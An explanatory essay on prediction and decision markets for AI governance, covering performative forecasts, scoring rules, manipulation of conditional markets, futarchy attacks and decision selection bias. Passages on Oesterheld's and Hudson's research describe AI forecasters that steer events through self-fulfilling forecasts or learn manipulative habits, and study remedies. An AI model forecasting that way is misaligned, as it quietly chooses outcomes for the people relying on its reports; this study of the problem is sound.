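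When a single report settles a contract, the report's writers have the most power over the outcome. On Augur, a decentralised platform that Chakraborty and Das describe, the people who vote on what happened can also bet on the answer. A contract that depended on one evaluator's report about an AI model would create a similar conflict of interest, because the choice between "serious" and "moderate" in one sentence could decide who wins. One precaution is to bar the writers from trading, though a friend could place the bet for them.

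Manipulation of this kind also harms people who never look at the market. In Dai and colleagues' model, it makes the price of Bitcoin itself a worse guide to its value. If bets gave people a reason to distort leaderboards or incident reports, customers and regulators who rely on them would also be misled.

### When the forecast itself changes the event

Forecasters who don't interfere with an event or its measurement may still influence the outcome by publishing their forecasts. Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts don't affect outcomes, and traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956.

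Suppose AI companies have agreed to a voluntary pause, and a respected forecaster announces a probability p that the agreement will collapse. Companies are more likely to drop out if they expect others to, so say the announcement makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after everyone has heard it, is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

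The sponsor uses a quadratic score, which penalizes the forecaster by the square of the gap between her forecast p and the outcome. If q is the true probability after the announcement, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| Announced probability | True probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
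| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast has the worst expected score. The expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the first term measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Announcing 0 or 1 creates an error of 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the second term from 0.25 to 0.16. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would still announce 0.50. The problem arises when a forecaster maximises her score and knows how people will react.

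*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes not self-consistent, and that under fairly mild assumptions it almost never is. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

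The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes/no question under the quadratic score, if raising the forecast by ten percentage points moves the true probability by at most one point, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most five points. A forecaster whose forecasts influence companies and governments can therefore gain much more by distorting them than an obscure forecaster, who can gain little.

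Another problem is that several forecasts may be self-consistent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out to be correct if published. The quadratic score gives the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts the same expected penalty of 0.09, although publishing the 90 per cent forecast would probably ruin the bank. Checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal that the system had, in effect, chosen between these outcomes.

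### Remedies and their limits

For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as the sponsor likes. These rules penalize errors very unevenly. In the pause example, keeping the forecast within one percentage point of the truth would mean penalizing a small error near two thirds about 1,200 times as heavily as the same error near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no proper scoring rule can offer the same guarantee for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

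Another remedy is to ask for repeated forecasts and reward each one for matching the probability that the previous announcement produced. If the first forecast that the pause would collapse were 0.90, the next three would be 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and the series would settle at 0.50. This could work for a figure that the forecaster updates every week while the agreement lasts, but not for a single urgent warning. In the bank example, the first forecast would also determine which of the self-consistent answers the series approached.

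A market can help if each trader is too small to move the published price much, because no trader then gains by using the price to steer the event. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that prices in such a market end up close to a self-consistent forecast. A trader with a large share of the money could still move the price, so the problem would return.

Competition between forecasters may work better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers advisers who forecast the results of each action a decision-maker might take. If the sponsor scores the advisers against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, they no longer benefit from steering the decision towards a predictable result.

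To try the same idea on the pause, suppose two forecasters each announce a probability, companies react to the average, and each forecaster earns the other's penalty minus her own. If one says 0 and the other says 0.50, the average is 0.25 and the true probability is 0.35. The first forecaster's expected penalty is 0.35 and the second's is 0.25, so the forecaster with the extreme answer loses. If both say 0.50, neither can gain by changing her answer.

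Hudson's result applies to forecasters with the same information, which real experts seldom have. Competition also can't restrain forecasters who care more about the event than about their scores. Two forecasters who both wanted the pause to collapse could each announce a probability of 1, and neither would score worse than the other.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that a simple class of scoring rules can remove the reward for manipulation if audits are added to the model. Others have proposed asking AI forecasters what would happen if nobody read their forecasts. The forecaster then has no influence to exploit, but the sponsor can check its accuracy only when officials actually leave the forecast unread, and few officials would agree to do that if it might warn of a catastrophe.

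### A manipulated price that comes true

When people react to a published price, manipulating it can become profitable. Smart and colleagues cite research suggesting that opinion polls can influence elections by changing what voters believe, and warn that market prices might do the same.

In the market described earlier, a trader who pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.80 could expect to lose $22.31 if the true probability stayed at 0.50. But if the contract is on the collapse of the pause, and companies react to its price as they did to the forecaster's announcement, a price of 0.80 raises the true probability to 0.68. Her contracts are then worth $94.27 on average, $2.64 more than she paid.

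Other traders could still profit by pushing the price back down, since 0.80 remains too high. If they do so before the companies react, the manipulator loses money as before. If they are slower, some companies may leave the agreement before the price falls.

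## Do traders still tell the truth when the price decides the policy?

Companies that abandon a pause because of a published price are choosing to react to it. Some proposals would tie decisions to prices more directly. In a decision market, which Hanson proposed in 1999, the sponsor opens one conditional market for each possible action and uses the prices to inform or determine the choice. The school board would be running a decision market if it adopted the literacy programme with the highest price.

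Suppose an agency must choose between two safety plans, A and B, for an AI system. It opens a market on each. A contract in the first market pays $1 if the system runs for a year under plan A without a serious incident, and a contract in the second does the same for plan B. When trading closes, the agency adopts the plan with the higher price. It settles that plan's market a year later and refunds every bet on the other plan, because nobody will learn how the rejected plan would have turned out.

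Because of the refund, traders earn money only from what they know about the plan the agency adopts, so they have a reason to influence which plan it chooses.

### How refunds reward a lie

In this example, both markets use the logarithmic market maker described earlier, with b = 100. The price of plan A is 0.80, which equals its true chance of success. The price of plan B is 0.50, although its true chance is 0.75. One trader knows all this, doesn't care which plan the agency adopts, and trades last.

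If she honestly raises B to 0.75, the agency adopts A and refunds her bet, so she earns nothing. If she raises B to 0.81, the agency adopts B, and her expected profit is

100 × [0.75 × log(0.81/0.50) + 0.25 × log(0.19/0.50)] ≈ $11.99.

The agency ends up with the worse plan and an inflated forecast of its success.

She can do better still by lying about A. If she pushes A down to 0.74 and raises B to its true value of 0.75, the agency again adopts B. It refunds her false bet against A, and she collects $13.08, the full value of what she knows about B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this "ex-post costless manipulation". Another trader could push A back up to 0.80 but would expect to earn only 99 cents. The manipulator would risk the same 99 cents to win $13.08, so she has much more reason to keep trading until the market closes.

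The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) summarises their result as showing that a neutral and fully informed trader may gain by getting a worse option chosen. Othman and Sandholm also showed that no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every trader if the sponsor always picks the action with the best forecast.

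A trader who knows that an option is dangerous can profit by lying so that it is chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and 40 per cent for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only one third. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she is honest about solar but pretends that wind has almost no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect to earn $23.10 for her solar forecast under the logarithmic rule with b = 100.

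An agency might use a decision market to choose between licensing an AI model and requiring more safeguards. A trader who had found a hidden fault in the model would then profit from her warning only if the agency licensed the model anyway.

### Choosing at random to keep traders honest

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives a solution. The sponsor picks an action by a lottery in which every action has some chance, then divides traders' gains and losses on the chosen action by its probability of being chosen. If plan B has a 1 per cent chance, a trader's result in B's market counts only one time in a hundred, but it is then a hundred times as large. Her expected profit is the same whatever chance the lottery gives B, so she no longer gains by making B look better than A.

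The table shows what the trader in the example can expect under each system.

| Prices she leaves | Plan that looks better | Expected profit with refunds | Expected profit with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.80, B at 0.75 (honest) | A | $0 | $13.08 |
| A at 0.80, B at 0.81 | B | $11.99 | $11.99 |
| A at 0.74, B at 0.75 | B | $13.08 | $12.09 |

A 2014 article by Chen and co-authors compares the sponsor to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know she usually marks question one, they will neglect the rest. They will prepare equally for every question only if she might mark any of them and gives extra weight to the ones she seldom picks.

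The lottery must give every action some chance of being chosen, however small. If it never chose plan B, two experts who agreed about A but disagreed about B would expect the same payment for any given forecast, so no payment rule could lead both to report what they believed. Chen and colleagues proved that the same problem arises with every decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance. Traders don't need to know the exact odds in advance, but they must trust that the lottery will include every action.

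Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested both systems on simple computer programs that learned from their rewards. Each program saw some coloured balls drawn from two urns and reported the chance that each urn was of the type the sponsor wanted. With a lottery, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When the sponsor always chose the better-looking urn, they learned to manipulate the forecasts, although the sponsor's choices were often still surprisingly good. The theorem shows that traders can gain by lying, but the harm depends on how far apart the options are. In the example with plans A and B, the lie leaves the agency with a plan that is five percentage points less safe.

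### What the lottery costs

The sponsor must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. It can make this rare, but only by making the payments very large. Suppose plan B has a 1 per cent chance in the lottery. If the agency draws B, the honest trader in the example wins $4,055 if the plan succeeds and loses $6,931 if it fails. Otherwise, her bet on B earns nothing. Someone who dislikes risk might well stay out, and the guarantee of honesty covers only people who care solely about their average profit. Like the guarantee for ordinary forecasting markets, it also covers only a trader who trades once.

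The sponsor divides what it owes on an action by the chance it gave that action, so its budget limits how small the chance can be. Chen and colleagues calculate the minimum chance as the most the sponsor might owe before this division, divided by its budget. For raising B from 0.50 to 0.75, the most it could owe before the division is $40.55, so a sponsor with $1,000 must give B a chance of at least 4.1 per cent.

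*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) redesigned the system so that people could buy contracts in the usual way. The trader would pay $69.31 for about 110 "yes" contracts on B and get no refund, whichever plan the agency drew. With a 1 per cent chance of B being drawn, each contract would pay $100 if the agency drew B and it succeeded. Her expected profit would still be $13.08, and she couldn't lose more than she paid. But she would lose all of it 99.25 per cent of the time, and the sponsor's largest possible loss on her bet would rise from $4,055 to $10,917. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) suggests that an insurer could take over the sponsor's risk. Insurance would make the cost predictable, but someone would still need enough money to cover the loss.

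### Could a regulator keep such a promise?

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to release an AI model now or require more safeguards. Market prices imply a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a million people if the agency releases the model now, and a 1 per cent chance if it waits. To keep traders honest, the agency must still leave some chance that it will release the model now.

With b = 100, the reward for a correction like the one in the earlier example averages about $13, which would not pay for much research. Increasing b to 100,000 raises the average reward to about $13,000. The next table shows what the lottery would involve at that value of b.

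| Chance of immediate release | Expected extra deaths from the lottery | Payment for one such correction if the agency draws release and no disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,900 | $4.05 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | $405 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.19 | $40.5 billion |

No agency could afford the payments required by a lottery safe enough to defend. Even with unlimited money, an agency that drew "release" would have every reason to cancel the draw. Traders would expect this and again assume that the agency would refund bets on release. Chen and colleagues doubted that even a manager choosing between two software developers would hire the slower one because of a draw, calling this "simply not credible behavior".

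It seems very unlikely that a regulator could commit to deciding a dangerous deployment by lottery. It could exclude immediate release from the draw, but traders would then have no reason to forecast the effects of release honestly, and the regulator most needs to understand those effects. The lottery would suit decisions where every option is acceptable and a mistake is easy to reverse, such as which of two audit methods to use for the next six months. Choosing the method by lottery would also help the regulator learn what effects each one has.

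### Ways to avoid the lottery

A sponsor can choose its preferred action every time if it asks one expert for a recommendation and pays her a share of the result. Suppose she receives $100 if the adopted plan succeeds, and she believes plan A has an 80% chance of success and plan B has a 75% chance. She expects $80 from recommending A and $75 from recommending B, so she recommends A. Chen and colleagues proved that a version of this works for any sponsor that wants the highest expected value. They left open how to extend it to several experts, so the sponsor loses the pooled knowledge that a market was meant to provide.

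Scoring advisers against each other, as described earlier, would also let the sponsor simply take the action it prefers, provided the advisers have the same information. In Hudson's small experiments, training AI forecasters this way made them more accurate and could remove manipulative habits they had already learned.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) instead propose paying traders for predicting something the sponsor already knows, so that payment doesn't depend on what the sponsor decides.

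For example, an agency might run a confidential test that a safe AI model passes two thirds of the time and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. Traders bet on whether the model passed. A trader who thinks the model has a 0.75 chance of being safe should put the chance of a pass at 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.58. The agency can work backwards from 0.58 to 0.75, then update on the test result. The chance that the model is safe rises to 0.86 if it passed and falls to 0.60 if it failed. The agency can pay the traders immediately and then make whatever decision it thinks best.

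Because the test is unreliable, traders earn less from good information about the model. With b = 100, a trader who raises the forecast of a pass from 0.50 to 0.58 has an expected profit of only $1.40, about a tenth of what the same knowledge would earn if the market could settle on the model's actual safety. The agency could make up the difference with a larger subsidy.

The method also requires the agency to report its test result honestly and to know how reliable the test is. The result must be independent of the traders' information, except that both depend on whether the model is safe. In a simulation of the method, programs that learned from their rewards performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the programs' information. For sponsors with no test of their own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest having traders predict what one or two experts know. Those experts must not collude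 with the traders.

A leak of the agency's test result would be especially damaging. A trader who had seen it could profit without knowing anything else about the model. If the model passed and she pushed the price to 0.66, the agency would infer a 98 per cent chance that the model was safe. It would then add its own test result to that estimate, counting the same test twice. The agency could be sure something was wrong only if the price rose above two thirds, because no honest belief about the model could justify a higher chance of a pass than that.

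None of these designs shows how traders reached their forecasts. Brown and McCormick spent the autumn of 2025 trying to build a market that would reward people for being open about their reasoning. They wanted to let traders commit to changing their minds and challenge one another's sincerity, but could not work out how to do this without creating new ways to attack the market.

### When traders care which action wins

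The guarantees behind the lottery depend on traders caring only about their market profits. In the example, pushing B to 0.81 earns the trader $1.09 less on average than honesty does. But if the favoured plan has a 99 per cent chance in the lottery, the lie raises B's chance from 1 to 99 per cent. Anyone who would gain more than about $1.11 if plan B were adopted therefore does better by lying. With b = 100,000 the figure is about $1,110, which is still trivial for a company waiting for permission to sell a new AI model. The guarantee for proxy forecasts fails in the same way, because a trader who wants a particular decision can still accept a loss to get it, even though the payment no longer depends on the decision.

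*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) examines experts with such interests. Boutilier's solution, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is to compensate an expert whenever her forecast leads to a decision she dislikes, so that she becomes indifferent to the choice. The sponsor must know how much each decision is worth to her. If a licence were worth $10 million to an AI company, the agency would have to promise the company about $10 million in compensation for a refusal. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, whereas a safety regulator makes decisions to affect it.

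A price can still be informative when a trader has an outside interest in it. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies a case in which a health agency uses a market on next winter's flu to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker, which wants a high final price, trades first, and another trader follows. If everyone knows about the vaccine maker's interest, the market can in many cases still pool all the traders' information, because the company can prove it is telling the truth by making a bet that would be too expensive if it were lying.

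Suppose the company's private data imply either a 0.70 or a 0.30 chance of a severe flu season, and the company gains $1 for every percentage point on the final price. If the next trader believes the data imply 0.70, she will set the price at 0.70, which is worth $40 more to the company than a price of 0.30. With b = 100, a company whose data implied 0.30 would lose about $40.01 on average by pushing the price to 0.73, slightly more than the $40 it would gain. A company whose data implied 0.70 would lose only about 22 cents. The next trader can therefore infer from a price of 0.73 that the data imply 0.70, and she corrects the price to 0.70.

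The method fails if traders aren't sure whether the company has an outside interest. An honest trader with no such interest and good data would stop at 0.70. A company with the low figure could copy her at an expected loss of $33.89 and gain $40, and observers couldn't tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues proved that some information is always lost when an outside interest is large enough and its existence is uncertain.

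This gives a regulator a good reason to make traders declare their interests. The regulator can't assume that an anonymous market has no traders with such interests, and other traders can't correctly adjust for a bias they don't know about.

### Attacks by people who write the proposals

The people who propose a decision may also be the ones with the most to gain from it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 analysis, examines how they could exploit online organisations whose members own a tradeable token. Under "asset futarchy", such an organisation adopts a proposal if the market expects the token to be worth more if the proposal passes than if it fails. In the paper's examples, the price if it passes must be at least 2 per cent higher than the price if it fails. The figures are illustrative and don't come from recorded attacks.

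In one example, a member proposes that the organisation pay her $1 million for consulting work it doesn't need. Sceptics think the organisation's token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposer offers to buy any number of "pass" tokens at $1.02, overpaying by four cents on each. Opponents would have to sell her more than 25 million tokens for her losses to exceed the $1 million. If they sell only 10 million, she loses $400,000 on the trades and comes out $600,000 ahead. Many members will not sell, because they want to keep their tokens even if the organisation wastes some money. If the proposal fails, the market refunds her purchases, so the attempt costs her little more than the submission fee.

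A proposer can also treat the promised work as optional. Suppose a project pays $300,000 and would cost $180,000 to carry out. If opponents sell few tokens, keeping the price up might cost $120,000, and the proposer can take the money without doing the work. If they sell so many that keeping the price up would cost $300,000, she does the work instead, which justifies the high price.

Vague proposals discourage opponents from betting. In another example, a sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a proposal with confidential terms is bad. She would earn $26,000 by betting against it if the terms are bad, but lose $60,000 if they are good. Her expected loss is $8,400, so she does not bet, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad. A proposer might also make a plan look better than it is by submitting it before an important detail is settled, so that it tends to pass when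 the news turns out to be good.

A threat can get a proposal passed even if every price is accurate. Suppose a supplier asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 to the organisation, and says it will withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965, so the grant passes even at a "pass" price of $0.99.

An AI company applying for a licence could try most of these. It could keep the details of its safeguards confidential, promise precautions that it would build only if sceptics bet heavily against it, or threaten to withdraw a model that hospitals already use.

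A commenter on the analysis thought the danger was mostly theoretical, because traders who saw one wasteful proposal pass would expect more to follow, so the "pass" price should fall by far more than the cost of that proposal. He said he would value his tokens 5 to 10 per cent lower after such a vote, even if the direct loss were only 1 or 2 per cent. The author replied that the vote might only reveal an existing weakness, and that many members would still prefer to keep their tokens. The commenter's argument seems strongest where outsiders can bet against a proposal without owning tokens, an arrangement the analysis also recommends.

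Its other defences include enforceable contracts, penalties for threats, and rejecting vague proposals before trading begins. These defences need human reviewers, who could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's. That is a serious drawback for an organisation meant to run without anyone in charge. A government agency could adopt these defences more easily, because it already employs people who can reject incomplete applications and punish broken promises. But its reviewers would decide which proposals could be traded on, and a company that could not move the price might try to influence the reviewers instead.

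## Do conditional prices show what a policy would cause?

A decision market can point an agency towards the wrong policy even if every trader is honest and nobody tries to steer the decision. A conditional price estimates what will happen if the agency adopts a policy. That can differ from what the policy would cause, because the agency's choice may reveal something traders didn't know. Hanson calls this gap decision selection bias. It matters most for futarchy, his plan to use conditional prices to decide which policies become law.

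### How futarchy would work

Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* proposes letting voters decide what they want and using betting markets to decide how to get it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with GDP and adding health, leisure and the environment. Traders would then buy and sell contracts that pay in proportion to that measure. Each proposal would have two markets, one conditional on passing it and one conditional on rejecting it, and would become law if the price in the first was clearly higher.

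Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, argues that democracies often adopt policies that somebody already knew to be harmful. He thinks markets are better at drawing out such knowledge, and that it is easy enough to tell afterwards whether a country has become rich and happy or poor and miserable. He cites orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and election markets that beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. This is good evidence that markets can forecast, but orange juice traders don't affect the weather they are forecasting, and none of the evidence compares policies chosen by markets with policies chosen by governments.

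Hanson approaches his proposal to choose policies by conditional prices as an engineer, who will work on an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success if success would be worth thirty times what he put in. He would start with laboratory tests and company decisions, such as whether to dismiss a chief executive, then try agencies such as central banks, and only later national government.

His detailed version of the rule includes a veto, in case the representatives have defined welfare badly. Suppose they forgot to count losses from AI-enabled fraud, so that licensing a certain model would raise measured welfare while making people worse off. Traders who expect the representatives to correct the definition could bet that the licence will lower welfare as measured by the definition in force a year from now. If prices in that market clearly implied such a drop, the proposal would fail.

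Hanson also considers disasters so large that nobody would be left to settle the bets. Suppose one AI policy would bring welfare of 110 if people survive but carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, while a safer policy would bring 100. Traders can collect only if people survive, so they would price the policies at 110 and 100, and the dangerous one would be adopted. If extinction counted as zero, the dangerous policy would be worth 99, less than the safer one. Hanson suggests adding to the welfare measure an estimate of how close the country has come to destruction. The market would then depend on expert judgement about near misses.

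### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Suppose a regulator can pause work on a new AI model, and the public thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the model is dangerous. The regulator has confidential test results and pauses 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Without a pause, the chance of a serious incident is 0.50 for a dangerous model and 0.02 for a safe one. A pause halves both figures, to 0.25 and 0.01.

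The table shows what traders should expect in 1,000 such cases.

| Model | Regulator's decision | Number of cases | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Pause | 180 | 45 |
| Dangerous | No pause | 20 | 10 |
| Safe | Pause | 80 | 0.8 |
| Safe | No pause | 720 | 14.4 |

Pausing every model would halve the chance of an incident, from 0.116 if the regulator paused none to 0.058. Conditional prices would make pausing seem to raise it more than fivefold. The regulator pauses 260 models, of which 45.8 have an incident on average, so an honest trader prices an incident given a pause at 45.8/260, or about 0.18. It leaves 740 models alone, of which 24.4 have an incident on average, so the price given no pause is about 0.03.

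Traders are right to treat a pause as evidence that the model is dangerous and to bet accordingly. Their bets reflect that evidence, so the difference between the two prices is not the effect of pausing. If the regulator pauses the right models, the difference could make pausing look harmful, and a legislator who misread it might take away the regulator's power to pause.

The whole error arises because the regulator knows test results that traders don't. If traders could see the results, then for a dangerous model they would price an incident at 0.25 with a pause and 0.50 without one, and for a safe model at 0.01 and 0.02. Either pair shows that pausing halves the risk. A leak would have the same effect, since a trader who had seen the results would have good reason to move the prices to those levels. In this respect, a market full of insiders would be a better guide than a market with none.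 So an official who doesn't know where traders got their information can't tell whether the gap between two conditional prices measures a policy's effect or traders' guesses about what the regulator knows.

A little hidden knowledge is enough to reverse the ranking. If the regulator's tests were so weak that it paused 63 per cent of dangerous models and 37 per cent of safe ones, the two prices would be almost equal, at about 0.08. If the tests were any better, pausing would look harmful.

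AI forecasters face the same difficulty when the question contains a condition. In Abaluck's template, for example, the forecaster estimates the chance of a catastrophe if OpenAI releases GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards. A company might release a model without them only if its own tests had gone well. An honest conditional forecast would then be lower than the risk that the missing safeguards would create.

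### An early warning from 2015

Hanson knew about the problem from the start. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list decision selection bias as a potential difficulty, along with thin markets and traders with an incentive to bias the price. In 2015, a writer using the name Anders_H gave a full example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

In the example, American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely cases. Clinton wins in three and Bush in four, and an attack happens in one case from each group. The conditional prices are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush. But who wins doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any of the seven cases, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever the voters elect. The prices differ only because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power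 is linked to both the election result and the attack.

Anders_H considered running one set of markets for a world in which Kim stays in power and another for a world in which he falls. In the AI example, separate markets for dangerous and safe models would give the right answer. This works only if someone can later establish which case applied, and few officials could certify whether a model that never caused an incident had been dangerous. The number of sets also doubles with each yes/no fact that might matter, so ten facts would require 1,024 sets. Anders_H was confident in only one remedy, an absolute promise to choose the president by the market price alone.

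### Two coins

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in 2022 and again in 2025 that even such a promise would not help. The main example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way up, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. A sponsor who wants heads should therefore prefer coin A. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

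Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, in which the organiser would reveal whether coin B was the heads coin or the tails coin 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. They were right to, because if B was the heads coin, its price would rise and the contracts would pay $1, and if it was the tails coin, its price would collapse and everyone would get their money back. If traders expected the market to pick the wrong coin 5 per cent of the time after the announcement, a contract on B would be worth 0.59 × 0.95/(0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05), or about 96 cents.

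By the time the market closed, however, the truth about B was public and the prices were correct. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the market might close before the truth came out. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. If B has the higher price until one of these happens, a contract on B is worth 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. Half the time the market closes before the announcement, and the organiser flips the worse coin.

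With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If coin B had only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin, a contract on it would still be worth 62 cents, so the market would favour it over a coin with a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. In the same way, a market could favour an AI safety plan that would either work perfectly or fail completely over a more reliable plan, if traders expected a decisive test result but the agency might have to choose before it arrived.

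### Hanson's remedies

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He blamed information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody makes the decision. If nothing can be learned in between, the decision can't reveal anything that the price has left out. For the market that might close on any day, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. The price for flipping B now would then be B's true value, 59 cents.

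That solves the problem in the example, but a government would find it hard to do the same. An agency that has to consult the public, or give a company time to respond, will learn new information after the market closes. Ignoring that information would make its decision worse, but if traders expect the agency to use it, the bias returns.

Letting the market decide also leaves the agency's own knowledge unused. Suppose a pause is justified only if it cuts the chance of an incident by at least five percentage points. If traders bet honestly using only public information, the prices in the earlier example would be 0.058 with a pause and 0.116 without. The difference is 5.8 points, so following the market would mean pausing every model. Four fifths of those models would be safe, and pausing a safe model would reduce its chance of an incident by only one point.

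Hanson suggests letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market, or publishing the information. Either would make the price reflect the test results. But some of the results may be an AI company's trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could use. Staff who trade might also be tempted to misreport what they know to influence the decision, as the theory of decision markets predicts.

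*Decision Selection Bias* argues that the problem is rare. It gives an example in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, and this happens because the board knows more than the traders. When the paper varies the relationship between the company's value with and without the executive, prices usually favour the better choice. But this shows only that the bias is rare among the cases the paper considers. A safety regulator's job is partly to find out what the public doesn't know, and it pauses models because they are dangerous, so its decisions are especially likely to have the relationship that makes prices misleading.

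He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. That would do less harm than adopting bad proposals at random, and it should give good estimates of what happens without a policy. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the AI example suggests that it would. If the regulator cancelled 5 per cent of its pauses at random, the price given no pause would rise only from 0.033 to 0.038, because most of the models it didn't pause would still be ones it thought safe. A separate market on models whose pause was cancelled at random would have a price of about 0.35, against 0.18 for paused models, which correctly shows that pausing halves the risk.

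However, bets in that separate market would count in only 1.3 per cent of cases, and in each of those cases the regulator would have to let a model it had meant to pause keep running.

### Acting at random once in a thousand times

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a response to Dynomight, takes randomisation further. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out.) The decision-maker announces that 99.9 per cent of the time it will cancel all bets and do as it likes. In the other 0.1 per cent, it will choose an action at random and the bets will count. Because traders can make money only when the choice is random and therefore reveals nothing, their prices estimate what each action would cause. In the AI example, the prices would be 0.058 with a pause and 0.116 without.

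This does remove the bias, but regulators would find it as hard to carry out as the lottery that keeps traders honest.

The scheme also makes trading less attractive. A trader who sets aside $1,000 for a month gives up about $3.33 if she could have earned 4 per cent a year elsewhere. If her bet counts one time in a thousand, she must expect to make $3,333 when it does count just to break even, so small errors in the price are not worth correcting. Supporters reply that a sponsor could offer $10 million in subsidies that apply only when the bets count, and insure itself against that payout for about $10,010. That would make winning more profitable, but the trader would still have to set her own money aside. A better suggestion is for the sponsor to run 1,000 markets and announce that exactly one will count, so that the same $1,000 can support a bet in each. But the sponsor would then need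 1,000 decisions and be willing to leave one of them to chance.

A random choice also can't measure the effects of people expecting a policy. One commenter raised a version of this point using Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts your choice and acts on the prediction before you choose. For example, AI companies might take more care because they expect the regulator to pause dangerous models. They would take the same care whatever the result of the rare random draw, so market prices would understate the value of having such a regulator.

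### Can the market mislead itself?

In January 2026 another critic argued that futarchy would be biased even if the market made every decision and officials knew nothing that traders didn't, because traders would try to guess what other traders knew. The critic called futarchy parasitic because traders would use votes on policy to bet on the state of the economy, and everyone else would have to live with the bad policies.

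The critic's example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that good and bad times are equally likely, that national welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad, and that the statue would lower it by 1 either way. Traders believe a market would approve such a luxury in 80 per cent of good times and 20 per cent of bad ones. They therefore expect welfare to be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 91 if the statue is approved and 68 if it is rejected. The market approves the statue because 91 is higher than 68, even though everyone knows the statue would lower welfare.

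Conversely, a market might reject a pause on AI development that would have helped. If traders believed that the market would approve a pause only when somebody had learned of a serious danger, the price given a pause would be low.

The prices in this example are not entirely stable. If they always favoured the statue, the market would approve it in good times and bad, so approval would no longer reveal anything about the economy. The price given approval would then fall to 79, the correct value. The price given rejection should be 80, but it could stay at 68, because the market would refund every bet conditional on rejection and nobody would lose money by being wrong. The statue would still go ahead, and anyone checking the record would find that the price given approval had been accurate.

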